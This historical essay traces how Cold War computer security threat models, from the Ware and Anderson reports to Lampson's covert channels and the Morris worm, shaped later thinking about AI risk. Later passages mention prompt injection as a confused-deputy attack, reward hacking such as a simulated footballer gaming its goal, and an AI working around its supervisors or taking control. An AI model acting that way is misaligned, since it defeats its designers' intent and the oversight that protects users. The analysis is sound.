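# How computer security's threat models shaped thinking about AI risk

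## What a threat model is, and how computer security came to assume a human attacker

Computer security is the field of protecting computers, and the information in them, from people who want to read, alter or destroy what they have no permission to touch. It took shape in the United States in the late 1960s, largely with funding from the Department of Defense. Its practitioners work from a threat model, which is an explicit description of what they want to protect, whom they want to protect it from, what those people can do, and which parts of the system the defenders trust.

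Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed many ideas from computer security, and they disagree about how well those ideas fit. Some worry mainly about people who attack or misuse AI systems, which is close to the problem computer security already had. Others worry about alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, and in that case the harm may come from the system itself. Computer security's way of thinking was built around human attackers, and how well it serves both concerns depends on what its builders assumed. Most of those assumptions appear in a handful of papers and military reports from 1967 to 1973.

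### What a threat model contains

Suppose the owner of a village pharmacy keeps its opioids in a locked cabinet and wonders whether the lock is good enough. She first has to decide what she is protecting, which is the drugs and perhaps the record book, and then whom she is protecting it from. A steel door and an alarm are enough against a burglar with a crowbar and ten minutes. They don't help against an assistant who has a key and takes two tablets a week, which she would need a second signature and a monthly count to address. In either case, she still has to trust someone, at least the locksmith and the wholesaler.

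The burglar and the assistant are threat actors, or adversaries. The counter and the delivery hatch are trust boundaries, where she checks goods and requests because she does not trust the other side. Her rule about who may open the cabinet is a security policy, and any violation of it is a breach, even if no tablets go missing.

The same owner also worries about handing a customer the wrong bottle. That is a question of safety, which in its basic sense means preventing accidents, while security means preventing harm that somebody is trying to cause. (Safety engineers have since written formal standards with narrower definitions.) Some measures serve both purposes, but the reasoning behind them differs. If staff confuse two similar bottles once in ten thousand prescriptions, moving the bottles to separate shelves lowers the rate, and it stays low. But a thief who finds the door barred will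 try the window. Past frequencies therefore predict accidents fairly well but thefts poorly, so a security engineer asks what somebody looking for a weakness could do.

In *Computer Security from the Trojan Wars to the Present*, a set of lecture slides on the field's history, Pfleeger quotes the computer scientist Butler Lampson's remark that a community of "friendly and infallible users" could do without any protection. Users who make mistakes create a safety problem, while unfriendly users create a security problem.

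### Strangers in one memory

In the 1950s computers usually ran one job at a time. Users handed in punched cards and came back later for the output. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a history of the US military's role in computer security, dates specific concern about the subject to the arrival of time-sharing, which let several people use one machine seemingly at once. By 1963 a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could serve 24 users over telephone lines. Their programs and data now shared main memory, and they sat at terminals out of sight of each other and of the operators.

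The designers of these systems already had to keep programs apart, because a bug in one could overwrite another. Universities worried mostly about such accidents and paid little attention to the possibility that one user might read another's files. MacKenzie used a time-sharing system at Edinburgh for years. Even in the late 1980s, it accepted a four-letter password that could be an ordinary English word and never had to be changed.

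The armed services could not be so relaxed, and in April 1967 two speakers at a computer conference in Atlantic City explained why. The first was Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked closely with the military. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, Ware (1967) wrote that a shared machine could leak information through its personnel, its hardware, its software and above all its communication lines, which were vulnerable to eavesdropping and wiretaps. He added that a foreign government might use its professional intelligence service against a computer network.

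Ware then handed over to Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects the US government's classified communications. Peters argued that a military system had to do more than stop one program from overwriting another by mistake. As MacKenzie and Pottinger report his point, programs "must be considered to be hostile", and so, by extension, must their users.

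Assuming a human attacker changed what memory protection needed to do. Several products on the market in 1967 stopped a program from writing outside its own area of memory but not from reading there. A designer worried about accidents blocks stray writes because they wreck other people's work. A stray read does no damage, so it matters only if someone wants to know what is there. Peters, with classified files in mind, rated protection against reading as highly as protection against writing.

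He also wanted the monitor, as people then called the operating system, to police operators as well as users. He said an official authority should approve it, and only a few well-tested pieces of its code should have access to all of memory. He thought such a monitor would cost perhaps 10 percent more than an ordinary one.

The computers at MIT and in the Pentagon were much alike, but their owners feared different things. This fits the conclusion of *Computer Security Discourse at RAND, SDC, and NSA (1958-1970)* (2016), which uses oral histories and declassified papers to trace computer security in the same years to cultural and political forces as well as material ones.

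### The Ware report: labels for people and files

Meanwhile, a defense contractor had proposed selling commercial customers time on a mainframe it was using for a classified aircraft project, and the Department of Defense discovered that it had no policy on this. In October 1967 the department set up a task force chaired by Ware, which produced the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually known as the Ware report. The government kept the report classified for nine years. In a note on the report, Ware (2000) credits it with launching computer security inside the department and, in time, elsewhere.

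The task force sorted the dangers into accidental disclosure, deliberate penetration and physical attack, and set the last aside. A hardware fault or a bug might pass one user's data to another. A spy might tap a line or use a trap door, a hidden entry point that bypasses the controls. A legitimate user might guess his way into other people's files, and an agent might get himself hired. A diagram of the whole installation shows bugs and failing circuits, along with people at nearly every point: an operator who could replace the supervisor program, a systems programmer who could disable the protective features, and a maintenance man who could disable those in the hardware.

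This account did not clearly separate accidents from attacks. The members thought the most serious software risk was a loophole that the designers had not foreseen. Such a loophole could cause an accident, but the members could also imagine an attacker looking for one.

When a user's program attempts a forbidden instruction, the programmer may have made a mistake or may be probing the defences, and the event looks the same from inside the machine. The Defense Science Board panel considered it safest to suspend the program at once. But programmers make such mistakes all day, so the panel suggested a delay of perhaps a minute before the user could carry on. The delay would be ten seconds if the user had declared that he was debugging and the security officer had confirmed it, and longer for repeat offenders.

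The task force took its rules from the government's existing system for paper documents. That system graded documents as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and gave people clearances on the same scale, with compartments for special subjects such as nuclear weapons. A reader also needed a "need to know", an official finding that his job required the material. Under the report's plan, every user, terminal, file and job would have a "security flag" combining these restrictions, and the computer would compare the flags. MacKenzie and Pottinger summarise the basic rule as "no read up", meaning that someone with a Secret clearance may open Secret, Confidential and Unclassified files but not Top Secret ones.

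The task force considered whether different rules would make computers easier to secure, but rejected the idea because it meant tailoring the structure to fit the machine. Keeping the existing rules meant that designers knew what counted as a breach before anyone wrote code. The rules were still hard to apply. A computer can use two unremarkable figures to calculate a bomber's range, which may be more secret than either figure, so the labels on the inputs don't determine how to label the output. The task force left that judgement to the person directing the computation.

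It also made a user responsible for all action at his terminal from the time he proved his identity until the session ended.

It concluded that existing technology could secure a "closed" system, in which every user had a clearance and the military protected every terminal and line. That technology could not secure an "open" system, with uncleared users on unprotected lines, because nobody could verify that a large body of software was free of errors.

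### The Anderson report: the enemy has an account

Roger Schell, an Air Force major, complained that the Ware panel had listed the problems but offered almost no solutions. In February 1972 he commissioned another study, led by the consultant James P. Anderson. Anderson built the resulting report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), around the malicious user.

Until then, the Air Force had usually protected a computer by locking it up, guarding its communication lines and clearing every user to the level of the most secret file on it. Anderson wrote that this removed the threat from inside "by definition". He estimated that it also cost about $100 million a year in duplicate computers, night-time scheduling and clearances for people who had no other use for them. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances, and some with none, to write and run programs on one machine.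 On such a machine, the attacker already has legitimate access and doesn't need to break in.

Anderson wrote that commercial designers assumed a benign environment with no malicious users, and that they built what controls they had "to contain accidents or errors". In the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), he argued that a time-sharing system was not secure just because it protected users from each other's buggy programs. Such systems generally gave limited protection against accidents, but virtually none gave any against a deliberate attack. He granted that accidental disclosure was probably rarer on shared computers than with paper documents, and that it was seldom a disaster because the person who came across the secret was generally harmless. The Air Force kept users with different clearances off the same machine because it feared an agent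 in place, a fear that many people dismissed as paranoid.

He explained that he chose the words "malicious user" to avoid futile arguments about motive, because the defence had no need to distinguish a foreign agent from a disgruntled clerk. The term simplified the attacker to what he could do and reach, but the attacker was still a user, a person with an account and a purpose of his own.

The evidence that such a user would succeed came from tiger teams, groups that tested systems by trying to break into them. No known attempt had failed. Anderson still did not trust tiger teams to establish that a system was secure, because a team that found nothing would prove only that the state of the system was unknown. Repairs did not help much either. After a break-in on one large system, workers spent 10 to 15 man-years making over 250 changes, but a second team got in with less than a man-week of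 effort. Anderson estimated what it would take to build and to defeat different kinds of defence.

| State of the system | Cost to obtain | Cost for a malicious user to penetrate |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | nothing | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts rewritten | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigned from scratch | $10 million | "blocked" |

The last entry is a hope, since nobody had yet built such a system. The other figures are the panel's estimates, though the first two are based on experience with actual break-ins.

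The reference monitor was to do the blocking, by checking every access a program attempted against a list of what its user was allowed to do. The list is like a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and "read", "write" or nothing in each square. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that it operate on every access, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

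He used the Honeywell 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III, as an example of a system that failed these conditions. The hardware confined a user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call on the operating system to read or print anything. Most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, so the second condition was not met. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, the operating system was also far too big to meet the third. Tiger teams had already shown that it did not meet the first.

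His remedy was to put the software that did the checking into a security kernel, a small core beneath the rest of the operating system. If the kernel was correct, errors elsewhere could not compromise security. The Air Force later commissioned a demonstration kernel with about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. MacKenzie and Pottinger point out that a small kernel also needed fewer programmers, which made it easier to watch for a hostile one planting a trap door. When the Digital Equipment Corporation later wrote a security kernel for its VAX computers, it kept the development machine off the company network, in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory.

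In his second volume, Anderson also asks designers to begin by writing down the system's use, its environment, the threat and the range of authorisations. In his own entries, the use was general programming at several levels of secrecy, the environment was open use, the threat was a malicious user, and the authorisations ran from Unclassified to Top Secret. Together these amount to a threat model, though he did not call it one. It also had exclusions, since the reference monitor depended on the system having identified its users correctly, on guards and locks protecting the building, and on the hardware working.

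### Bell and LaPadula: no write down

A kernel that enforced only "no read up" turned out to give too little protection. With paper documents, the government trusted a cleared officer not to copy a Secret report into an Unclassified folder, but a program he runs could do so without his knowledge. Daniel Edwards of the NSA, a member of Anderson's panel, introduced the term "Trojan horse" for such a program, which does its advertised job while secretly breaking the rules. Because it runs with the officer's clearance, it can read anything he is allowed to read and then write the contents somewhere the spy can reach.

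David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the Mitre Corporation, dealt with this in a mathematical model. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, borrowed their basic concepts from general systems theory and set out to give "security" and "compromise" precise meanings. The model has subjects, which are users and the programs running for them, and objects, such as files. Leave compartments aside and write L(x) for the level of x, with Unclassified lowest and Top Secret highest. The two main rules are then:

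- **Simple security property (no read up):** a subject s may read an object o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- **\*-property, pronounced "star property" (no write down):** if s has object a open for reading and object b open for writing at the same time, then L(b) ≥ L(a).

Suppose the officer runs a sorting program that is secretly a Trojan horse. The program opens a Secret file, which it is allowed to do. When it then tries to write to an Unclassified file, the kernel blocks the write because Unclassified is below Secret. This protection works even if nobody has inspected the program or suspects it.

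Bell and LaPadula also proved that security in this sense is inductive. If the system starts in a secure state, and the kernel permits only changes that satisfy the two rules and a third about permissions that users grant each other, then every later state is also secure. The kernel therefore only has to check each change as it happens. In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that such a kernel would withstand even "clever attacks that the kernel designers never contemplated". The approach appealed mainly because it offered a way out of the race in which tiger teams kept finding flaws and developers kept repairing them.

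The guarantee applied only to what the model covered, and real systems needed exceptions almost at once. A program that manages printing has to read Top Secret files and send Unclassified ones to the Unclassified printer, which the \*-property forbids. Designers therefore exempted such programs as "trusted subjects", and each exemption added to the code that somebody had to verify. Progress in proving whole systems correct was slow through the 1970s.

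### The inherited assumptions

Nobody in this group wrote out a list of premises, but five of them can be read off the designs.

1. **The attacker is a person, or acts for one.** A program may be hostile, as a Trojan horse is, but only because somebody wrote or planted it for a purpose. Anderson admitted that there was no evidence so far of anyone planting a trap door in commercial software. He planned for it anyway, because a person who wanted to could. Faults and bugs stayed on the Ware report's list of dangers, and the later designs treat them chiefly as openings for such a person.

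2. **The rules of permitted use are known in advance.** The classification system came from an executive order and was older than the machines. Bell and LaPadula's proof depends on having rules of this kind, since it shows that a system obeys them and has no bearing on whether they are the right ones. The bomber-range example was an early sign of trouble: there the machine produced something that the existing labels did not cover.

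3. **A program carries its user's authority.** Anderson required that a program reach only what its user was entitled to reach, whoever had written it, and he applied this to the operating system too whenever it worked on a user's behalf. A program therefore has no standing of its own in the scheme. The Trojan horse strains the assumption, because it uses the officer's authority against his wishes. Bell and LaPadula responded by restricting where any program may write while it has secrets open, which left the link between program and user as it was.

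4. **The trusted part can be small, and people can check it.** Peters wanted this in 1967 and Anderson made it a condition. It is as much a claim about engineering as a principle, and the printing program already told against it.

5. **The defender must plan for the worst case.** An attacker needs one flaw and will look until he finds it, so a low rate of failure is no comfort. The argument is sound for an opponent with enough patience and money, and the military had such an opponent in mind. Looking back on the official security criteria that grew out of this work, Ware (1997), in *New vistas on info-system security*, wrote that they had assumed a "well-funded, diligent, persistent, technically smart foreign opponent" and protection at any cost. A business, he noted, has more to fear from insiders, crackers and everyday mistakes, and it weighs the price of a safeguard against the loss it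 expects.

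## How security thinkers treated programs that act on their own, 1973 to 2021

By 1972 the US Air Force's advisers on computer security accepted that a program could be hostile, and they assumed that someone had made it hostile. Over the following decades programmers wrote software that copied itself from machine to machine, hid from the people looking for it, and did unplanned damage. The original papers only partly support the idea that the security profession treated such software mostly as a tool, which a person uses to pursue a goal, and rarely as an agent, which pursues a goal itself.

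### Programs with an owner elsewhere

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973), then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, considered a customer who uses someone else's program on a shared computer to work out his taxes. The customer can already stop the program from opening any files except those he gives it. But it can still harm him by doing the job badly, or by doing it well and passing his figures to its owner. Lampson called preventing this leak the confinement problem.

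The program can leak the figures in obvious ways, such as writing them to a file in its owner's directory or sending a message to another program the owner controls. It can also use routes that are harder to see. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the program can encode a few digits in the amount. Or it can switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use while a second program measures how the machine's performance changes. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, because nobody designed it to carry information.

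One of his examples relies only on the rule that a program can't write to a file while another program is reading it. The tax program opens a certain file for reading to send a 1, and leaves it closed to send a 0. The owner's program then tries to open the same file for writing, and interprets a refusal as 1 and success as 0. The two programs use two more files in the same way to signal that they are ready for the next bit. The tax program can send the customer's whole return like this without writing anything, and a kernel that checked only Bell and LaPadula's rules on reading and writing could permit every step.

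Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but the program would no longer work, since it needs the operating system to fetch its input. Lampson proposed letting a confined program call another only if the customer trusts the second program or the system confines it too. To prevent leaks through the bill and the covert channels, the customer decides beforehand what the charge will be and how the program will load the machine. The operating system then makes the program match these choices, slowing it down or adding pointless disk traffic if necessary. If this is too expensive, the customer can settle for limiting how fast information leaks out.

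In Lampson's account, only the program's owner has hostile intent, and he is waiting to collect the customer's data. The defences don't depend on that assumption, because Lampson wanted to confine an arbitrary program, and a bill fixed in advance can't carry a message from anyone. His picture of the threat matters more for what it excludes, which is the danger that the program does its job badly. He set that danger aside partly because he saw no general remedy short of certifying the program, and partly because the customer would at least have the wrong answers as evidence when he asked for his money back. That evidence is available only to a customer who can tell right answers from wrong ones.

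Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a programmer could hide malicious code in a program so that it didn't appear in the program's source. His example was a compiler, which translates the source code people write into the binary code a computer runs. He first added code that recognised the Unix login program and mistranslated it, so that it would let him into any account with a password he had chosen. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have spotted this, so he added more code that recognised the compiler's own source and put both additions back in when compiling it. He could then compile this version once, install the result, and delete both additions from the source.

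The source code no longer contained the additions. But programmers compile each new version of the compiler with the existing one, so every later version would still carry them, and so would every login program it produced.

Thompson explained the trick with a harmless example. A programmer has to tell the compiler the numeric code for a new character only once. After that, the compiler's binary contains the number, and the programmer can remove it from the source. Thompson thought this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

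Thompson still distinguished a bug from a Trojan horse by whether somebody had put it there deliberately. Since reading the source code would not expose his trick, he told his audience not to trust any code they had not written entirely themselves, "especially code from companies that employ people like me". He spent the rest of the lecture on teenage intruders, and argued that breaking into a computer should carry the same stigma as breaking into a neighbour's house. His advice to judge software by the people who wrote it is sensible as long as those people know what their software will do.

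### Damage without an enemy

In 1988, Norm Hardy published his best-known story, about an incident with no clear villain. It happened in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler and its billing records in the same directory, SYSX. It gave the compiler permission to write files there so that it could collect statistics on how people used the programming language. Users could also ask the compiler to write debugging output to a file of their choice. One day a user chose the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, found that it did, and let it overwrite the bills.

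In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy asked who was to blame. The programmers had written correct code, but it became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler its extra permission. Making the compiler reject that one file name would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and rejecting the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare kept adding clauses to its rule for opening a file until it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

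Hardy traced the trouble to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had both the user's permissions and its own, and it could not indicate which it was using for a given request. He called such a program a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone who lacks that authority can trick into using it for them. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler holds a token for the statistics file, and the user supplies one for his own output file. A user who has no token for the billing file cannot direct output there.

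Anderson had wanted every program to have access only to what its user could access. That rule would have protected the bills, but it would also have prevented the compiler from recording its statistics. A useful program sometimes needs authority that its user lacks, and then it is no longer only acting on the user's behalf.

Hardy refers to a "crime" but doesn't give the user a motive, writing only that some user came to know the file's name. The user may have been malicious or just curious, and the capability works equally well against both. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in a document redirect an AI model that is working for someone else. Security researchers now describe this as a modern confused deputy.

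At Lampson's research centre in Palo Alto, a program had meanwhile caused trouble without anyone tricking it. The centre had over 100 Alto computers on one network, many of them idle at night, and two researchers wanted to use them together. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) described software that ran in segments, one on each of several machines. The segments exchanged messages, and when one stopped responding, the others found an idle computer and loaded a new copy onto it. The name came from a science-fiction novel by John Brunner, in which a "tapeworm" program gets loose in a network and nobody can kill it. The Xerox worms displayed a cartoon of the day on people's screens, made wake-up calls by telephone, and tested the network's connections.

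One night the researchers left a small worm running, and the next morning they found dozens of machines dead. They guessed that a copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between computers and crashed each machine it reached, so the worm, still short of a segment, kept trying another. Restarting a computer didn't help because the worm soon took it over again, and some of the machines were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp had worried vaguely about such a failure and had built in an emergency stop, a special message that ordered every segment on the network to quit. The message stopped the worm, leaving 100 dead machines around the building.

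Shoch and Hupp looked for the cause of such episodes in how the worm regulated itself. If a fault split the network, for instance, each half of a two-segment worm would treat the other as lost and start a replacement, leaving two worms once the fault was repaired. They made the segments exchange more information, and had a segment shut itself down if it kept missing the others' reports. They also wrote a separate "worm watcher" program that could restrict or stop a worm that grew too large. After that the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month. Shoch and Hupp published the work as a contribution to distributed computing.

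### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that broke into other people's computers. It exploited flaws in a mail program and in a program for looking up users, guessed passwords, and used trusted-host settings, which let users of one machine log in to another without a password. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor network security was. He designed the worm to spread widely while using little of each computer's processing time.

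Morris's worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, because several copies would slow the machine down and reveal the worm. Morris expected programmers to defend their machines by falsely reporting that a copy was there, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how often the worm would reach machines that already had it, and computers filled with copies until many stopped working.

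Eugene Spafford of Purdue University, who fought the worm and studied its decompiled code, found other reasons for the overload. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) explained that a copy that had agreed to quit did so only after guessing many passwords, and that copies on a busy machine could fail to find each other. He found no instructions to destroy anything and no mechanism to halt the spread. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent anonymous advice on how to kill the worm, but the clogged network delayed it until it was too late. Spafford estimated that the worm affected less than 5 percent of the machines on the network. The court estimated that dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

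Spafford recalls that people were asking who had written the worm, and why, before anyone had stopped it. *The internet worm*, another analysis of the decompiled code, attributed the worm's attacks to "a knowledgeable insider". Spafford was more careful, refusing to infer a motive from the code, and found it odd that so many colleagues felt able to. He also argued for classifying such programs by how they spread, because he thought intent was too hard to establish. Yet his conclusions were largely about people. He blamed a breakdown of ethics as well as lapses in security, and urged computer scientists to stop romanticising vandals. The appeal court upheld Morris's conviction without requiring proof that he had meant to cause the damage.

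In this case there was a culprit, and identifying Morris explained why the worm was on the network but not why the computers stopped working. They stopped because of a wrong estimate and some faulty code, much as at Xerox. Morris had made things worse by planning for a human opponent, since he included the one-in-seven rule to defeat programmers who might fake an answer.

### Malicious code and human threats

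The US Army later commissioned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to assess the threats to commercial hardware and software. *Threat Assessment of Malicious Code and External Attacks* (Bassham and Polk, 1992) had one chapter on malicious code (viruses and worms) and another on human threats (insiders, hackers and "phone phreaks", who specialised in the telephone system).

This arrangement appears to treat programs as attackers alongside people. It is also practical, since a defender can find a known virus by searching a disk for its code but can't find disgruntled employees that way. But the malicious code in the assessment always has an author. Bassham and Polk write that viruses "evolved" as their authors tried to make them harder to detect, and they put the verb in quotation marks.

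The assessment records the Xerox worms as a legitimate use of the technique and notes that people who wrote malicious worms later had the same problem of too many copies running at once. But it does not list useful software that runs out of control as a threat. Its insiders are also people, legitimate users who misuse their access. The title on the cover has "External Attacks" where the title on the data sheet at the back has "Human Threats", although the chapter on human threats begins with insiders.

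### WarGames

The film *WarGames*, released in June 1983, features both a computer break-in and a machine out of control. A teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The military has recently given that computer control of its missiles, replacing crews who might hesitate to fire. The computer cannot distinguish the game from a real war and begins trying to launch the missiles, although the boy means no harm and no general has ordered an attack.

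Willis Ware, who had warned about shared computers in 1967, was one of the people who advised the screenwriters. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, the writer Lawrence Lasker recalls Ware talking about NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. The military said that NORAD's computers had no contact with the outside world, but Ware called that "a load of malarkey", because people left an open door so that they could work from home at weekends. Lasker was remembering this decades later, but his account agrees with what Ware had written about communication lines. He reports Ware's view only on how outsiders could get into the computers, not on whether a computer might start a war.

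The writers heard about that danger from James Hartinger, the general who commanded NORAD. He told them the Defense Department kept pressing him to take humans out of the loop so the system could react faster. He also said that there had been false alarms, and that he slept well because he knew he was in charge.

President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, remembers Nancy Reagan asking whether that could really happen. He took her to mean a computer malfunction that nearly led to a nuclear disaster. Four days later the president asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could someone break into our most sensitive computers?" New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) takes the wording of the question from the journalist Fred Kaplan's history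 of cyber war. A week later Vessey told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought.

Vessey's staff had passed the question to Don Latham, a former NSA official who ran communications and intelligence for the Pentagon. This eventually led to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). The directive stated that hostile intelligence agencies were already exploiting government systems extensively, and that terrorists and criminals could do so too. Latham's draft put the NSA in charge of protecting them all. Congress later rejected this because it did not want the agency involved in Americans' daily lives. Members also watched clips from the film at hearings on computer crime, which helped lead to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the law under which prosecutors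 charged Morris.

The film probably did less than the story implies. The Central Intelligence Agency's archive lists a White House draft of *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) under the date 1 September 1983, less than three months after Reagan's question. If the date is right, officials either moved quickly or had already begun. Kaplan (2016) himself writes that a small group of scientists and spies had been worrying about intruders for more than a decade. Latham's office knew about communications security, so it could answer a question about break-ins. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the film's writers, says the film also led the authorities to take weapons systems offline and put more humans in the loop, but he offers no evidence.

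### Machines that need no enemy

Before computer security existed as a field, Alan Turing and I. J. Good had written about the danger of machines more intelligent than people. Both knew a great deal about human adversaries, having worked together at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, breaking German naval ciphers. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing suggested that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human abilities, and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design even better machines. Such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, he added, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

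Neither man presented this as a security problem. The danger in their arguments comes from how capable the machine is, and does not involve stolen files or access rules. Good's condition concerns the machine's disposition, which a reference monitor cannot check. The military panels that began work a few years later did not address it.

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and prominent security writer, defined a hack broadly as a clever use of a system's rules that defeats their purpose. This definition covers tax loopholes as well as software flaws. He expected people to use AI systems to look for such loopholes, and he expected the systems to also find them unasked while pursuing carelessly stated goals.

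One of Schneier's examples is a simulated footballer that had to learn to score past a goalkeeper. It learned to kick the ball out of play, because the goalkeeper then had to throw it back in and left the goal undefended. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Schneier thought hacks that nobody had asked an AI to find were more dangerous than those it was asked to find, since people might never learn that they had happened. Volkswagen's engineers knew they were cheating when they rigged cars to pass emissions tests, but an AI system that found the same solution would have no concept of cheating.

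"Rarely agents" is therefore fair if an agent must act on ends that no person gave it. Of the security specialists discussed here, only Schneier comes close to that idea, and even the AI systems he describes start from a goal that somebody set badly. "Mostly tools" is less fair. The programs in Lampson's and Thompson's papers carry out the wishes of somebody absent rather than those of the person running them, which makes them agents in the older sense of the word, like an estate agent or a spy. Security writers designed defences against the programs themselves, but expected them to be working for someone.

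They were right about the software of the time, because no compiler or worm had aims of its own. But the habit left out harm for which nobody could find a culprit. Tymshare's lost bills led to a better design for permissions, and Xerox's crashed computers led to better control of worms. Yet as NIST's list shows, security thinkers still didn't count such events as a kind of threat. All this evidence comes from well-known American documents, so it shows how influential people reasoned but not how many working engineers thought otherwise.

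### Accidents in one paper, misuse in another

By the mid-2010s machine learning worked well enough for researchers to discuss its dangers in practical terms, and two widely read papers divided up the subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) covered accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because going through it is quicker than going round, cover up a mess so that it no longer sees any, or try out a wet mop on an electrical socket. These examples involve no attacker, and the remedies the paper discusses are better objectives, better supervision and safer ways of learning. It mentions attacks on machine-learning systems and abuse of them only as related subjects that other researchers were studying.

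In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin, Clark and colleagues considered only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine somebody else's security. Their scenarios include automated hacking, drone attacks and targeted propaganda. They recommended that AI researchers borrow methods from computer security, such as red teaming, the modern version of the tiger teams' trial break-ins.

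Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers, so the two definitions reflect a division of labour rather than a disagreement. Neither fits well when an AI system works around its supervisors in pursuit of a badly stated goal. Under the 2016 definition this is an accident, however methodically the system does it, and the 2018 definition covers it only if a person is behind it.

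## The view that AI systems are software that people attack and misuse

Most security professionals in 2026 hold the human-attacker view: they treat an AI system as software that people may attack or use to attack others. They see people as the main danger, as their predecessors did with compilers and worms, but they can still think AI systems are unreliable.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer attacks, takes this position. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, the agency judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, launched the review in November with a warning about an unprecedented rise in incidents. He said this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack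 us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne blamed old flaws, which organisations had tolerated for too long and attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale.

People use the phrase "AI security" for several different jobs, usually with an outside opponent in mind. Engineers who came to AI from cybersecurity often mean protecting AI systems from people who manipulate them. Others mean using AI to attack or defend ordinary software. In AI safety circles, the phrase often means stopping a foreign state from stealing a leading company's models. A company can succeed at one of these jobs and fail at another. For example, it can guard its models perfectly against theft and still sell one that reveals customers' records to anyone who words a request cleverly. Programmers can usually fix a leak in ordinary software by patching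 the code, but a leaky model may need retraining, and sometimes its owner has to accept the risk.

### Who counts as a threat actor

NIST, the US standards institute, published its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* in 2012 for federal agencies, and many other organisations also use it. The guide sorts the possible sources of harm into four types.

| Type of source | What it covers | What the assessor rates |
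|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Individuals, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on computers | Capability, intent and targeting |
| Accidental | Mistakes people make in their everyday work | Range of effects |
| Structural | Equipment or software that fails through age, lack of resources or conditions beyond its expected limits | Range of effects |
| Environmental | Disasters, and failures of outside infrastructure such as the power grid | Range of effects |

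Every adversary on the list is a person or a group of people. The guide divides individuals into outsiders and several grades of insider, and it lists competitors, suppliers, partners and customers among the organisations that might attack.

Assessors treat adversaries differently from accidents because adversaries have purposes. They score an adversary's intent on a scale that runs from defacing a website without caring who notices to crippling an organisation's core work from inside its systems, and use the scores to estimate how likely an attack is. They don't expect an attack that would take more skill than any adversary has or that wouldn't get an adversary what he wants. The guide calls it "threat shifting" when adversaries change their plans in response to a safeguard. For accidents and breakdowns, assessors estimate only how likely they are and how far the damage would spread.

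The institute has since published a separate catalogue of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies each attack by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong results, extract private information from it, or bypass its restrictions to misuse it. The attacker's capabilities depend on what they control, which may be some of the training data, the questions put to the model, the documents it reads or the model itself.

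Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. Their catalogue uses "misaligned outputs" for an attack in which someone manipulates the system into serving the attacker's aims instead of the user's. An alignment researcher would use the phrase for a model with the wrong goal.

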